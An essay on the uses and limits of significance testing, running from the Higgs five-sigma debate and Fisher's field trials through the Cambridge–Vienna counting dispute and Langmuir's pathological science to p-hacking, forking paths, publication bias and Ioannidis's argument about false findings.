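CERN announced the new particle on 4 July 2012. Six days later the statistician Tony O'Hagan, prompted by a question from the Bayesian Dennis Lindley, wrote to the mailing list of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis. His *Higgs Boson* reprints the letter and summarises the more than thirty substantive replies. The letter asked why physicists needed such extreme evidence, whether anyone had told them "what bad science" frequentist analysis was, and whether even this p-value might be an illusion produced by a huge amount of data. O'Hagan later said that the provocative wording was his own, not Lindley's.

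The first question rested on a serious Bayesian argument that very strong evidence is necessary only if the particle was very improbable beforehand or a false announcement would be disastrous. For a normally distributed measurement, the largest Bayes factor that any alternative can reach is e^(Z²/2), which is about 90 at three sigma and 270,000 at five. Somebody who started at even odds could therefore be almost 99% sure at three sigma. The real figure would be lower because the mass was unknown, but *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) notes that most physicists would have bet on the Higgs boson well before there was direct evidence.

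The replies mostly defended the other condition. Respondents said that the search had taken some 45 years and billions of dollars, and that a false claim could have lost the field its credibility and funding. They also cited the many places searched, the three-sigma effects that had vanished, and the many ways an analysis of such complicated data could go wrong. But *more on statistical reasoning and higgs* (2012) prints a reply from a physicist, identified as LL, who called the rule "an unfortunate tradition" that journal editors applied more readily than physicists did.

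O'Hagan's question about large samples assumes that a null hypothesis is never exactly true, so enough data will always reject it. That worry is reasonable in psychology, where almost any two groups of people differ slightly, but weaker in particle physics. Cousins points out that hundreds of searches for particles beyond the Standard Model have failed to reject the model, and that even a tiny real departure from it would matter because it could reveal a new force. Physicists also have unusually good grounds for their probability calculations, because particles of the same type are identical and quantum mechanics makes their behaviour random. This is why Bateman's formula described Rutherford's alpha particles so well.

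A p-value can't show that an effect is the one a theory predicts. In an example from Lyons, background should produce 10 events, a theory predicts 100, and the experiment records 31. The count is 5.3 sigma above background, but it is so far below 100 that the data are about 120 million times more probable under background alone than under the theory. Both hypotheses are probably wrong. The Higgs teams therefore estimated the strength of the signal as well as testing whether it was zero, and the estimate roughly matched the Standard Model's prediction.

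O'Hagan became more sympathetic to the physicists, but still thought five sigma was "a fudge". He thought they would have announced the particle at 99.99% certainty if they could have justified that figure, but because they couldn't, they demanded an absurdly high significance to cover everything their analysis left out. He thought a Bayesian analysis would be better but very demanding, mainly because someone would have to quantify all the possible mistakes.

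In *Experimental Flukes and Statistical Modeling in the Higgs Discovery*, Mayo rejects 99.99% certainty as the goal. Mayo argues that physicists believed in the Higgs boson before they built the collider, so a high probability for it would not have shown that they had discovered anything. This is a good objection to using posteriors to announce discoveries, but a weaker one to Bayes factors, which leave out the prior odds. Mayo replies that a Bayes factor depends on the chosen alternative, whereas a significance test can reveal an effect that nobody has thought of.

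Mayo's example is a bump at 750 GeV that ATLAS and CMS both reported in December 2015. No theory had predicted it. After correction for the look-elsewhere effect, its significance was only about 2 sigma at ATLAS and 1.6 at CMS, but theorists wrote more than 250 papers about it within months. The bump disappeared when the teams collected more data in 2016. It is therefore a better example of why physicists want a strict threshold than of how they discover new things with significance tests.

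### Fisher's fields

Farm experiments had a problem that more careful measurement couldn't solve. Fisher joined the Rothamsted agricultural station north of London in 1919. *The Contributions of Rothamsted to the Development of the Science of Statistics* (Fisher, 1934) reports that researchers there had measured their land and weighed their crops very accurately, but their results were much less precise than their measurements because the soil varied considerably, even within pieces of land they had chosen for being uniform.

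Fisher divided the land into many small plots and repeated each treatment on several of them. This replication reduces the effect of the soil on the treatment averages. It is also the only way to estimate how much error remains, since the variation between plots treated alike shows the effect of the soil alone.

The estimate is valid only if the arrangement of the plots includes an element of chance. Suppose a field becomes 2% more fertile with each plot towards the east, and the experimenter always puts the fertilizer on the eastern plot of a pair. The fertilized plot in every pair would then yield 2% more even if the fertilizer had no effect. Adding pairs would make the average look more precise without removing this bias. If a coin toss decides which plot in each pair gets the fertilizer, the gradient raises the measured difference in about half the pairs and lowers it in the others, and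 this variation becomes part of the estimated error. Fisher therefore treated the layout of the field and the analysis of the results as a single problem.

Fisher also wanted each experiment to test several factors at once. If half the plots receive phosphate, half receive nitrogen, and the experimenter balances the combinations, every plot provides information about both. In his example, 48 treatment combinations have three plots each, and all 144 plots contribute to each main comparison. Three separate experiments on the same land would have only 48 plots each. The combined experiment also shows whether phosphate works in a variety of conditions.

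None of this replaced careful work. Fisher listed accurate sowing, weighing and measuring among the ways to reduce error, and said that soil becomes the main problem only after the experimenter has made the other errors unimportant. That is close to the advice in Rutherford's supposed remark, but at Rothamsted, experiments that followed it still needed statistics.

### Averages and individuals

Physiologists had a different complaint. The French physiologist Claude Bernard, in *An Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine* (1865), ridiculed a colleague who had collected urine from the urinal of a busy railway station to analyse the average urine of Europeans. No such urine exists in any person, and mixing the samples destroyed the differences that a physiologist should explain. Bernard also thought it scientifically worthless for a surgeon to calculate that two out of five patients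 die from an operation, because the figure didn't explain why those two died and gave no certainty about the next patient.

Bernard believed that identical conditions always produce identical results, so he took variation to mean that the experimenter had missed a cause. This assumption was productive for someone who could cut a nerve in an animal and see what changed. It is less helpful to a patient who must choose today between an operation that kills 40% of patients and one that kills 10%, because the patient has good reason to prefer the second even if nobody knows what caused the deaths.

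Some of the best-known early psychologists also studied individuals. Science News reports the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's point that Ivan Pavlov discovered classical conditioning, Wolfgang Köhler developed Gestalt laws of perception and Jean Piaget formulated a theory of children's thinking, all without significance tests. They usually worked with one or a few subjects and simple descriptive statistics. Pavlov could repeat a procedure on the same dog and watch it salivate at the sound of a signal. Most people can see the grouping effects that Gestalt psychologists described just by looking at a drawing. These cases show that psychologists can make important discoveries without significance tests, but because they are all successes, they don't show how often researchers who worked the same way fooled themselves.

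B. F. Skinner made the study of individuals systematic in the 1930s. A rat in a box pressed a lever for food, and each press moved a pen one step up a moving roll of paper, so the slope of the line showed how fast the rat was pressing. Skinner changed the conditions, such as how often a press produced food, and looked for a change in the slope. An experimenter can restore the old conditions to see whether the old slope returns. If the rate changes every time the conditions do, in one animal after another, a p-value adds very little.

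Averages can also hide what Skinner wanted to see. Suppose ten rats each learn a task suddenly, going from no correct responses to all correct, but the first rat does so on trial 1, the second on trial 2, and so on. The average rises by ten percentage points per trial, so a graph of it would suggest gradual learning even though no rat learned gradually.

Skinner's method works only when the experimenter can reverse the effect. An experimenter can stop rewarding a rat, but can't make a child unlearn reading to test another teaching method.

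### The null ritual

Questions about teaching helped bring significance tests into psychology. According to Gigerenzer, the psychologists who wanted an objective procedure were keen to show educators and others that their field was useful. A school that must choose one teaching method for all its pupils wants to know which works better on average. Pupils vary a lot and the differences between teaching methods are often small, so Fisher's statistical methods for comparing fertilizers seemed a natural choice.

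Gigerenzer objects to the way textbooks turned those methods into what he calls the "null ritual". The researcher tests for "no difference" at the 0.05 level without specifying what the research hypothesis predicts, treats a significant result as support for that hypothesis, and follows the same procedure in every study. Science News cites a 2012 *Science* paper that concluded that looking at pictures of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* reduced religious belief. The proposed explanation was that the pictures had made people more analytical, but a significant result in a test of "no change" could not show this. An independent replication found no significant decline in belief.

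Geoffrey Loftus tried to reduce the emphasis on statistical significance when he edited the journal *Memory & Cognition* from 1993 to 1997. He asked authors to report averages and graphs showing how much individual scores varied, so that readers could judge how far an average might move in a repeat study. Most researchers continued to emphasise significance.

Particle physicists also test a hypothesis of no effect, so that step alone can't explain what went wrong in psychology. But they could calculate from the Standard Model how many Higgs bosons to expect at each possible mass, and they could work out beforehand how likely their experiment was to detect them. A psychologist whose theory implies only that belief will fall has no comparable prediction to check. Requiring five sigma in psychology would reduce false positives, but it would not supply such a prediction, and it would greatly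 reduce power unless researchers used far larger samples.

### Averaging, testing and rescuing bad data

The objections of Bernard, Gigerenzer and Fisher call for different remedies, although people who dislike statistics can quote the three as if they agreed. Bernard and Skinner objected to averages that describe no individual. The remedy is to measure individuals repeatedly or find out why they differ. A smaller p-value doesn't help, because it only makes researchers more confident about the average.

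Gigerenzer and Loftus objected to the routine use of significance tests. Loftus accepted averages, but wanted researchers to show them with their uncertainty instead of only declaring a result significant or not. Better apparatus doesn't meet this objection, because a very precise experiment can reject a null hypothesis that nobody believed and leave the interesting theories untested.

Fisher objected to using analysis to make up for a bad design. In his Rothamsted paper he wrote that statisticians had once displayed high correlations and significant results with some pride, as if these reflected personal skill. He thought a statistician's job was more like assaying a sample to find how much of value it contains. He quoted the American statistician E. B. Wilson's warning that researchers must sometimes abandon a problem for a while because they can't get adequate data. In a 1938 speech in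 India, Fisher compared consulting a statistician after an experiment to asking for a post-mortem: "He can perhaps say what the experiment died of."

Blackett's story about Rutherford and the research student fits this last objection best. Fisher might well have agreed that the student should repeat the experiment, but would have wanted the student to work out the statistics before starting.

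## Can a better experiment take the place of statistics?

Taken as advice about noise, Rutherford's supposed remark is often right. If an experimenter averages n independent measurements, the random error of the average is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the typical error of one measurement. As with Hammersley's random points, repetition reduces this slowly, and halving it takes four times as many measurements. An apparatus with half the noise does the same at once. With a tenth of the noise, a job that would have taken eight years would take about a month.

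The case for a better experiment is stronger still when the error is systematic. Suppose a balance has a random error of 2 grams per weighing and also reads 1 gram too high. The typical total error after n weighings is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{n}+1^2}$$

The root-mean-square error is 1.41 grams after 4 weighings and 1.02 grams after 100, and it never falls below 1 gram. But the standard error keeps shrinking. After 100 weighings it is 0.2 grams, so an empty pan would appear to weigh something at five sigma. To find the fault, somebody has to check the balance against a known weight.

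### The Cambridge–Vienna dispute

Rutherford's laboratory was involved in a long dispute that more data could not have settled. In 1919 he reported that alpha particles could knock protons out of nitrogen nuclei. He and James Chadwick then bombarded other light elements at Cambridge, and at first found protons from six elements in all. They counted the protons' flashes by eye, as Rutherford and Geiger had done with alpha particles, but the proton flashes were fainter.

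In 1922 Hans Pettersson, a Swedish oceanographer, came to the Institute for Radium Research in Vienna and began working with the physicist Gerhard Kirsch. According to *The Radioactivists* (Hughes, 1993), they reported in 1923 that beryllium, magnesium, lithium and silicon gave off protons too. They later added carbon to the list and came to think that all nuclei could disintegrate.

The Cambridge physicists suspected that the Vienna group was counting stray alpha particles from the radioactive source. To avoid these, Rutherford and Chadwick looked for protons at right angles to the beam. They detected protons from seven more elements, including magnesium and silicon, so Kirsch and Pettersson had been right about at least two of their four elements. Rutherford also had to give up his own discovery of a particle of mass 3, because what he had seen probably came from the source. But the laboratories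 still disagreed about carbon. The Vienna group counted many protons from it and the Cambridge group practically none.

Kirsch and Pettersson (1927), in *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch a-Partikeln*, argued that the Cambridge observers were missing faint flashes. The usual Vienna microscope gathered about 2.4 times as much light as the older Cambridge one. The Vienna group also used weaker sources, because strong ones made the whole screen glow. As a source decayed and the glow faded, they often counted at least twice as many flashes, relative to the source's strength, as they had at the start. They compared this to stars coming out at dusk. They correctly thought the disagreement was too large for ordinary experimental error. Counting for longer would have made each laboratory's result more precise without resolving the disagreement.

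Chadwick tried a brighter microscope and counted about the same number of flashes. He also checked his observers with a method that Geiger and a colleague had developed. Two people watch the same screen and mark each flash on a moving tape. If N flashes occur and the observers notice fractions λ₁ and λ₂ of them, then

$$N_1=\lambda_1 N,\qquad N_2=\lambda_2 N,\qquad C=\lambda_1\lambda_2 N$$

where C is the number that both mark. Dividing C by N₂ gives λ₁, so nobody needs to know N beforehand. If one observer marks 90 flashes, the other marks 80, and 72 coincide, the first noticed 72/80, or 90%, and the second 72/90, or 80%. The total was 100.

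Chadwick declared his observers trustworthy, but the formula for C assumes that the two people miss flashes independently. If some flashes are too faint for either of them to see, as the Vienna group suspected, both will look more efficient than they are. Hughes also found from the laboratory notebook that the check worked only up to about 20 flashes a minute, less than half the rate in a normal experiment.

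### Chadwick's test

Chadwick arrived in Vienna on 7 December 1927. On the Saturday evening he and the Vienna observers watched for protons from carbon bombarded with polonium's alpha particles. He saw none, and they found a few. On Monday 12 December he took over. He left the apparatus alone but chose the order of the counts himself, running the observers "up and down the scale like a cat on a piano", as he wrote to Rutherford, without telling them what they were looking at. He varied the absorber in front of the screen, which stopped scattered alpha particles if it was thick enough but should have let many protons through. For some counts he cut off the alpha particles. Hughes prints the results from Chadwick's letter:

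| Condition | Flashes in each 20-second count | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mm absorption (scattered alpha particles and any protons) | 13, 7, 11 | 10.3 |
| 8.3 mm (protons only) | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| 14.7 mm (protons only) | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| 36.3 mm (protons only) | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| 76.6 mm (protons only) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Alpha particles cut off | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

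The observers still reported flashes supposedly from protons, but no more often than they reported flashes with the alpha particles cut off. Judging so few counts takes some statistics. The 15 counts between 8.3 and 36.3 mm average 1.67 flashes, which is 0.58 (standard error 0.63) below the average with the alpha particles cut off. This is still compatible with a true proton rate of up to about half a flash per count. Chadwick was suitably careful, telling Rutherford that the results made it doubtful that carbon gave many protons but did not prove that it gave none. A second set of trials the next day gave consistent results.

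Modern nuclear masses confirm that he was right. An alpha particle needs at least 6.6 million electronvolts of energy to knock a proton out of ordinary carbon, and alpha particles from polonium have only 5.3 million.

Pettersson was furious. Stefan Meyer, the institute's director, offered to retract the work publicly, but Chadwick preferred to let the matter drop, as he knew Rutherford would. Hughes points out that silence suited Cambridge as well, because much of the evidence for Rutherford's nuclear atom came from counting flashes.

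### Who counted the flashes?

Chadwick gave his own account more than forty years later to Weiner (1969), in *Interview of James Chadwick*. He remembered that the three young women who did the counting had always known which condition they were observing until he stopped telling them. He did not suspect them of cheating, but thought their expectations had affected what they saw. Chadwick said that Pettersson preferred women for the task because they would not think while they counted. He also said that Pettersson described at least two of the three as Slavic, which Pettersson believed meant better eyesight.

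The letters from 1927 support the main points of Chadwick's account but not every detail. According to the letters, Pettersson used women because men got bored. Chadwick recalled arranging the test with Pettersson, but Hughes thinks Chadwick took advantage of Pettersson's absence. Chadwick also remembered the results as more decisive than he had said they were at the time.

His description of the women is less reliable. Rentetzi (2003), in *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Vienna, 1910-1938*, says they were apparently Elisabeth Kara-Michailova, Marietta Blau and Elisabeth Rona, all research scientists. Blau was developing a way to record protons on photographic plates, and Rona was the institute's expert on polonium. Kara-Michailova had helped to measure how much fainter proton flashes were than alpha flashes, which was central to the dispute. The "Slavic" label doesn't fit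 well either. According to Rentetzi (2004), in *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Interwar Vienna*, Kara-Michailova had a Bulgarian father and an English mother, and Rona came from a Jewish family in Budapest.

If Rentetzi is right, the observers who made the mistake were experts, not unskilled assistants. Their expertise may have made the mistake more likely, because they knew how many protons should get through each absorber.

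### The Davis–Barnes effect

For almost two years, hardly anyone outside Cambridge and Vienna knew what Chadwick had found. Meanwhile Bergen Davis and Arthur Barnes, physicists at Columbia University in New York, were relying on the same kind of counting. In their experiment, which Stone describes in *Pathological Science*, they sent alpha particles down a tube with a stream of electrons. An alpha particle that captured an electron would lose half its charge, so a magnet would bend its path less and the particle would miss the screen.

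Davis and Barnes found captures at 590 volts, where the electrons moved as fast as the alpha particles. They also found them at a series of other voltages that matched the electron speeds in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. At each of these voltages about 80% of the alpha particles seemed to capture an electron, yet the peaks were only 0.01 volts wide. Scanning the whole range in steps that small would have taken too long, so they calculated where the peaks should be and looked there.

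The American chemist Irving Langmuir visited the laboratory and had an assistant, Hull, switch the voltage on and off in an order that Barnes did not know. Barnes's counts still followed the voltage. Langmuir then noticed that Hull sat back in his chair whenever the voltage was off, because he had nothing to adjust, and that Barnes could see him. He asked Hull to set a wrong voltage instead of switching it off, and to adjust it just as carefully. After that, Barnes's counts no longer followed the voltage. Barnes immediately blamed the change on gas in the tube and misaligned electrodes.

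Davis and Barnes later repeated the work with a Geiger counter, failed to confirm it and published a retraction. They explained that they had already tested Barnes by changing the voltage without his knowledge, and had thought this check "entirely adequate".

Stone criticises them for publishing even after Langmuir's visit, but the order of events is uncertain. Hall, in *Pathological science*, dates a paper by Barnes to eight months after the visit, and Langmuir, in *Colloquium on Pathological Science*, starts the story in April 1929. Hughes dates the counting trials to April 1930, which would put Barnes's paper before the visit.

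### Langmuir's signs

Langmuir used the case in a 1953 talk on what he called pathological science, in which honest researchers fool themselves. The talk also covered extrasensory perception. He listed six signs:

- A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and the size of the effect hardly depends on the strength of the cause.
- The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or takes very many measurements to establish.
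- The researchers claim great accuracy.
- They propose fantastic theories that go against experience.
- They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
- The share of supporters rises to about half, then falls until everyone forgets the subject.

The second sign, an effect near the limit of detection, is close to Rutherford's remark. It is a good reason to check a result but not to reject it, because the first hints of the Higgs boson were also near that limit. The last sign is useful only to historians.

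Even repeating the experiment, as Rutherford supposedly told the student to do, can mislead if researchers do it only when they dislike the result. Around 1970, two experiments at CERN found a dip in the middle of a peak that physicists attributed to a single particle, the A₂ meson. A physicist from one of the teams told Stone that whenever a run failed to show the dip, the team checked the apparatus and always found something wrong. Stone asked whether they had also checked it when the dip appeared, and got no answer. Other experiments did not find the dip, and by 1972 physicists had stopped discussing it.

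### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos from CERN had reached its detector in Italy, 730 km away, about 61 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The statistical error was 6.9 nanoseconds and the estimated systematic error was 7.4. Added in quadrature, these make about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six sigma.

The measurement needed a lot of statistics. CERN produced the neutrinos in pulses about 10,500 nanoseconds long, and nobody could tell when in the pulse a particular neutrino had started, so the physicists had to compare the arrival times of some 16,000 neutrinos with the shape of the pulses. Critics wondered whether this comparison had gone wrong, so CERN sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long. With these short pulses, 20 neutrinos were enough. They arrived 62 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of just under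 4 nanoseconds.

This was a better experiment in the sense of Rutherford's remark, and it gave the same wrong result. The improvement removed a source of random error but left the timing system unchanged. In that system, a badly connected optical fibre delayed a signal by more than 70 nanoseconds, which a smaller clock error partly offset. After correcting both faults, the team found no significant difference from the speed of light. Another detector in the same laboratory, with its own timing equipment, also found none.

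### Variation that no instrument can remove

Rutherford's remark is least useful when most of the variation is in what researchers study, as with Fisher's soil. Suppose blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 units, and each reading adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The total standard deviation is √(15² + 5²) = 15.8. A perfect instrument would reduce it only to 15, so a trial comparing two groups would still need 90% as many patients. Measuring each patient before and after treatment can remove more of the variation, but this doesn't help if the outcome is an event like a first heart attack.

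The Physicians' Health Study gave about 22,000 American doctors either aspirin or a placebo. Its 1988 report counted heart attacks over about five years:

| Group | Doctors | Heart attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 11,037 | 104 | 0.94% |
| Placebo | 11,034 | 189 | 1.71% |

The difference is about five sigma, and amounts to about eight fewer heart attacks per thousand doctors taking aspirin, which would matter a great deal across a population. A trial with 100 doctors in each group would have expected about one heart attack in the aspirin group and two in the other. Better equipment would not have helped much, because doctors could already diagnose most heart attacks. Later trials made aspirin look less worthwhile for healthy people, partly because it causes bleeding, but weighing that harm against the benefit also takes statistics.

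Cost is another reason not to neglect the analysis. *statistics, or not* (2017), a mailing-list reply to Rutherford's remark, argues that data can be very expensive and that researchers owe their funders a decent analysis.

### Results that hit you between the eyes

Some results are so clear that nobody needs to calculate anything. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, called this the interocular traumatic test, which a result passes if its meaning hits you between the eyes. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage made the joke well known in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963). They thought that well-conducted experiments often pass the test, but warned that "the enthusiast's interocular trauma may be the skeptic's random error". They recommended a little arithmetic as an easy way to check.

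That advice is sensible, and it would have helped Rutherford and Geiger, who misjudged their 15-second counts by eye. But a significance test only checks whether chance could explain a result. Davis and Barnes reported a capture rate of 80%, which is striking without any statistics, and a test would also have rejected chance as the explanation. They needed someone to hide the voltage properly from the observer.

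### Meehl's paradox

Even a precise experiment with no systematic error may be a poor test of a theory. The psychologist Paul Meehl explained why in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). Physicists often test theories that predict a number. Rutherford's theory of scattering, for example, predicts that the number of alpha particles reaching a small screen falls by a factor of about 240,000 as the angle increases from 5° to 150°. Better measurements make such a theory easier to refute, because they can reveal smaller departures from the prediction.

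Psychologists more often predict only which of two groups will score higher, and count a significant difference in that direction as support. Meehl argued that because two groups of people almost always differ at least slightly, a precise enough test will nearly always find a significant difference, and a worthless theory has a 50% chance of predicting its direction correctly.

The table compares two wrong theories. The first predicts the exact difference between two groups and is wrong by 0.05 standard deviations. The second predicts only which group will score higher. It has no merit, but the groups happen to differ by 0.05 standard deviations in one direction or the other. Both tests use the 0.05 level, two-sided for the first theory and one-sided for the second.

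| People in each group | Chance that the first theory survives | Chance that the second theory gains support |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 49% |

Meehl had evidence that small differences are everywhere. In data on 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, 91% of the pairwise associations among 45 miscellaneous variables were statistically significant. The variables included birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking.

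His argument is weaker when the null hypothesis could be exactly true. In a psi experiment with cards, for example, a guesser's long-run hit rate should equal the chance rate exactly if telepathy does not exist. But this requires perfect shuffling and recording. With enough guesses, even a slight flaw in either would lead the test to reject the null hypothesis.

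## How can significance tests yield findings where there is nothing to find?

If telepathy does not exist, and an experimenter shuffles the cards perfectly and records every guess correctly, one planned test at the 0.05 level will still give a significant result about 5% of the time. In practice the rate can be much higher, even when nobody cheats and every calculation is correct.

### Many tests

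When the null hypothesis is true, a test at the 0.05 level avoids a false positive 95% of the time. Twenty independent tests all avoid one with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so

$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) = 1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

The look-elsewhere effect in physics is the same problem with many more places to look. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests at 0.0025 each, the probability of at least one false positive falls back to just under 5%. But this reduces power. A study with a 50% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level has only a 14% chance at 0.0025.

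Genetics shows both the problem and the remedy. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. Geneticists later tightened their significance level to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. The economist Daniel Benjamin, who has also worked in genetics, says in Scientific American's *The Significant Problem of P Values* that the current generation of studies has a very solid reputation.

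A geneticist can count the variants on the list, but the correction is much harder to apply when nobody knows how many tests a researcher tried.

### Flexible analysis

Psychologists make many small decisions between collecting data and reporting a result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, looked at how researchers had handled reaction times in about 30 articles. Some discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others set the limit at 150, 200 or 300. Any of these limits is defensible, so a researcher can try several and sincerely prefer the one that gives a significant result.

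To find out how much such freedom matters, they simulated experiments with no real effect, starting with 20 people in each group. They allowed the imaginary researcher various choices and counted how often at least one analysis was significant:

| Choices open to the researcher | False positives at 0.05 | False positives at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Two outcome measures, used separately or averaged | 9.5% | 2.2% |
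| (b) Ten more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| (c) Adjusting for gender, or looking for a different effect in men and women | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| (d) Three conditions, any of which can be dropped | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| a and b | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| a, b and c | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The combined rate is so high because the choices multiply. Three ways to measure the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways to treat gender and four ways to compare the conditions allow up to 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses of one experiment. These analyses overlap heavily, so the chance of at least one false positive is about the same as with 18 independent tests. The 61% is the rate for a researcher who uses all four kinds of freedom and reports any significant result, not the share of published findings that are false.

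Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment on a hypothesis that could not be true, that listening to a song makes people younger. They reported that 20 students had listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental that came free with Windows 7. After the analysis adjusted for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. The difference came from chance and the choice of analysis.

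Every statement in that report was true, but it left a lot out. The experiment had 34 students and a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. The researchers tested for significance after about every ten students and stopped when they liked the result. They had also asked the students ten other questions, including what the square root of 100 is. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

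Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that many researchers, including themselves, had readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. People thought this was wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk", but the simulations convinced the three that it was more like robbing a bank.

They proposed that authors disclose everything they had measured, tried and excluded. They also asked for at least 20 people per group, but came to regret that number because 20 is too few to reliably detect even that men are heavier than women. When they checked 23 articles in leading psychology journals that cited their recommendations, the most common reason for the citation was to justify a sample of just over 20, and only four articles cited them for full disclosure.

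### One analysis can be enough

Even a researcher who has run only one test can be misled if different data would have prompted a different analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that the false positive rate depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.

Suppose an experimenter tests equal numbers of men and women for telepathy, and nobody has any. She sees from the averages that the women's score is further from chance, and runs a significance test only on the women. Had the men's score been further from chance, she would have tested only the men. She runs only one test, but she gets a significant result whenever either group would have given one. Her false positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% instead of 5%, the same as if she had tested both groups.

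Real theories often allow many more analyses. In an example from Gelman and Loken, a researcher expects Democrats to do better at a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans at one about the military. If the effect appears only in men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological. If it appears only in women, the researcher can say that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide what to do with independents and where to divide a seven-point scale of party support. All these analyses would fit the original hypothesis, so having the hypothesis in advance does not solve the problem.

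They found signs of this in a published study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth. According to the study's supplement, an effect in the American sample was not significant on the full questionnaire but became significant after the researchers removed two unreliable items. Removing unreliable items is reasonable, but the researchers might never have looked for any if the full questionnaire had given a significant result.

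Gelman and Loken defend criticising people for analyses they never ran, which may seem unfair. They argue that a p-value is already a statement about data that never occurred, so anybody who uses one has to consider what would have happened with those data. They are right, but their criticism shows only that readers can't take a p-value at face value unless the researcher fixed the analysis beforehand, which preregistration can prove. It doesn't show that the effect is absent. The criticism applies to most published psychology, including the psychologist Daryl Bem's precognition experiments.

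### Selective publication

Journals and authors also filter results by preferring significant ones. Researchers call this publication bias, or the file-drawer problem, after the drawers where nonsignificant results are left. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, selected 3,066 claims from a sample of 200 papers without regard to whether the results were significant, and about 90% were.

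A 90% rate of significant results is suspiciously high. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would give significant results only 80% of the time. Researchers could reach 90% without leaving out nonsignificant results only if they almost never tested a wrong idea and nearly always used large enough samples.

The filter also exaggerates the size of effects, most of all when power is low. The coin guesser whose true hit rate is 55% reaches the required 59 hits in 100 only 24% of the time. A journal that prints only significant results could never print a score of 55, which would match the true rate. The scores that pass average 61.4 hits, so the guesser's advantage over chance looks like 11.4 percentage points instead of 5.

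People with no ability also sometimes reach 59 hits, and their scores then average 60.6. A reader who sees only the significant results would struggle to tell a small real ability from none. With a little over 600 guesses per experiment, which gives 80% power, the significant results from the 55% guesser would average about 55.7%. Larger samples therefore reduce both the exaggeration and the number of missed effects.

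### How many significant findings are true?

Even if researchers plan every test and publish every result, many significant findings can be false. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calculates the share that are true from the base rate of true hypotheses, the tests' power and the significance level.

Let π be the fraction of tested hypotheses that are true, meaning that the effect exists. Tests with power 1 − β find an effect in a fraction π(1 − β) of all cases, correctly. They also reject a true null hypothesis in a fraction (1 − π)α. The share of significant findings that are true is

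$$\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta)+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 50% power at the 0.05 level. They detect 50 of the 100 real effects. They also get false positives from 5% of the other 900 hypotheses, which makes 45. Only 50 of the 95 significant findings, or 53%, are true. The table changes the number of true hypotheses and leaves everything else the same:

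| True hypotheses in 1,000 | True positives | False positives | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 25 | 91% |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 10 | 5 | 49.5 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

If none of the hypotheses are true, the researchers still get 50 significant results. About ten of these have p-values below 0.01, and one is below 0.001. Greater power would not help, because there is nothing to detect. If psi does not exist, parapsychology is a field like this, and honest parapsychologists should expect a steady supply of significant results.

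Ioannidis calls a field with no real effects to find a "null field". If chance were the only source of error, the effects reported in such a field would scatter evenly around zero. He argues that if they don't, their average size measures the bias in the field's methods and reporting. In his hypothetical example, a literature links 60 nutrients to a cancer that no nutrient affects, and the strength of the reported links shows how biased the research was.

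Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler version of the formula. The odds that a significant finding is true equal the prior odds times the power, divided by the significance level. In the example, that is 1/9 × 0.50/0.05, or 10 to 9. At the 0.05 level, the prior odds can't be multiplied by more than 20, because power can't exceed 100%. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* applies this limit to psi, using purely illustrative prior odds of 1 in 10²⁰. One result significant at 0.05 would raise those odds to no more than 2 in 10¹⁹.

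### Is the pessimistic conclusion justified?

Ioannidis's title claims more than the formula shows. To support it, he added a term for bias, the proportion of otherwise non-significant results that researchers report as findings. In the worked example, a bias of 10% would add 5 true findings and about 86 false ones, lowering the share of findings that are true from 53% to 30%.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) replied that Ioannidis's argument was partly circular. In his examples, the only kinds of study whose findings ended up more likely true than false were those he had given at least even odds at the start. They objected that he treated every significant result alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05. They also thought his bias term made convincing evidence impossible. If bias makes 10% of all false hypotheses look true, a positive result can raise the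 odds by a factor of ten at most, however large the study.

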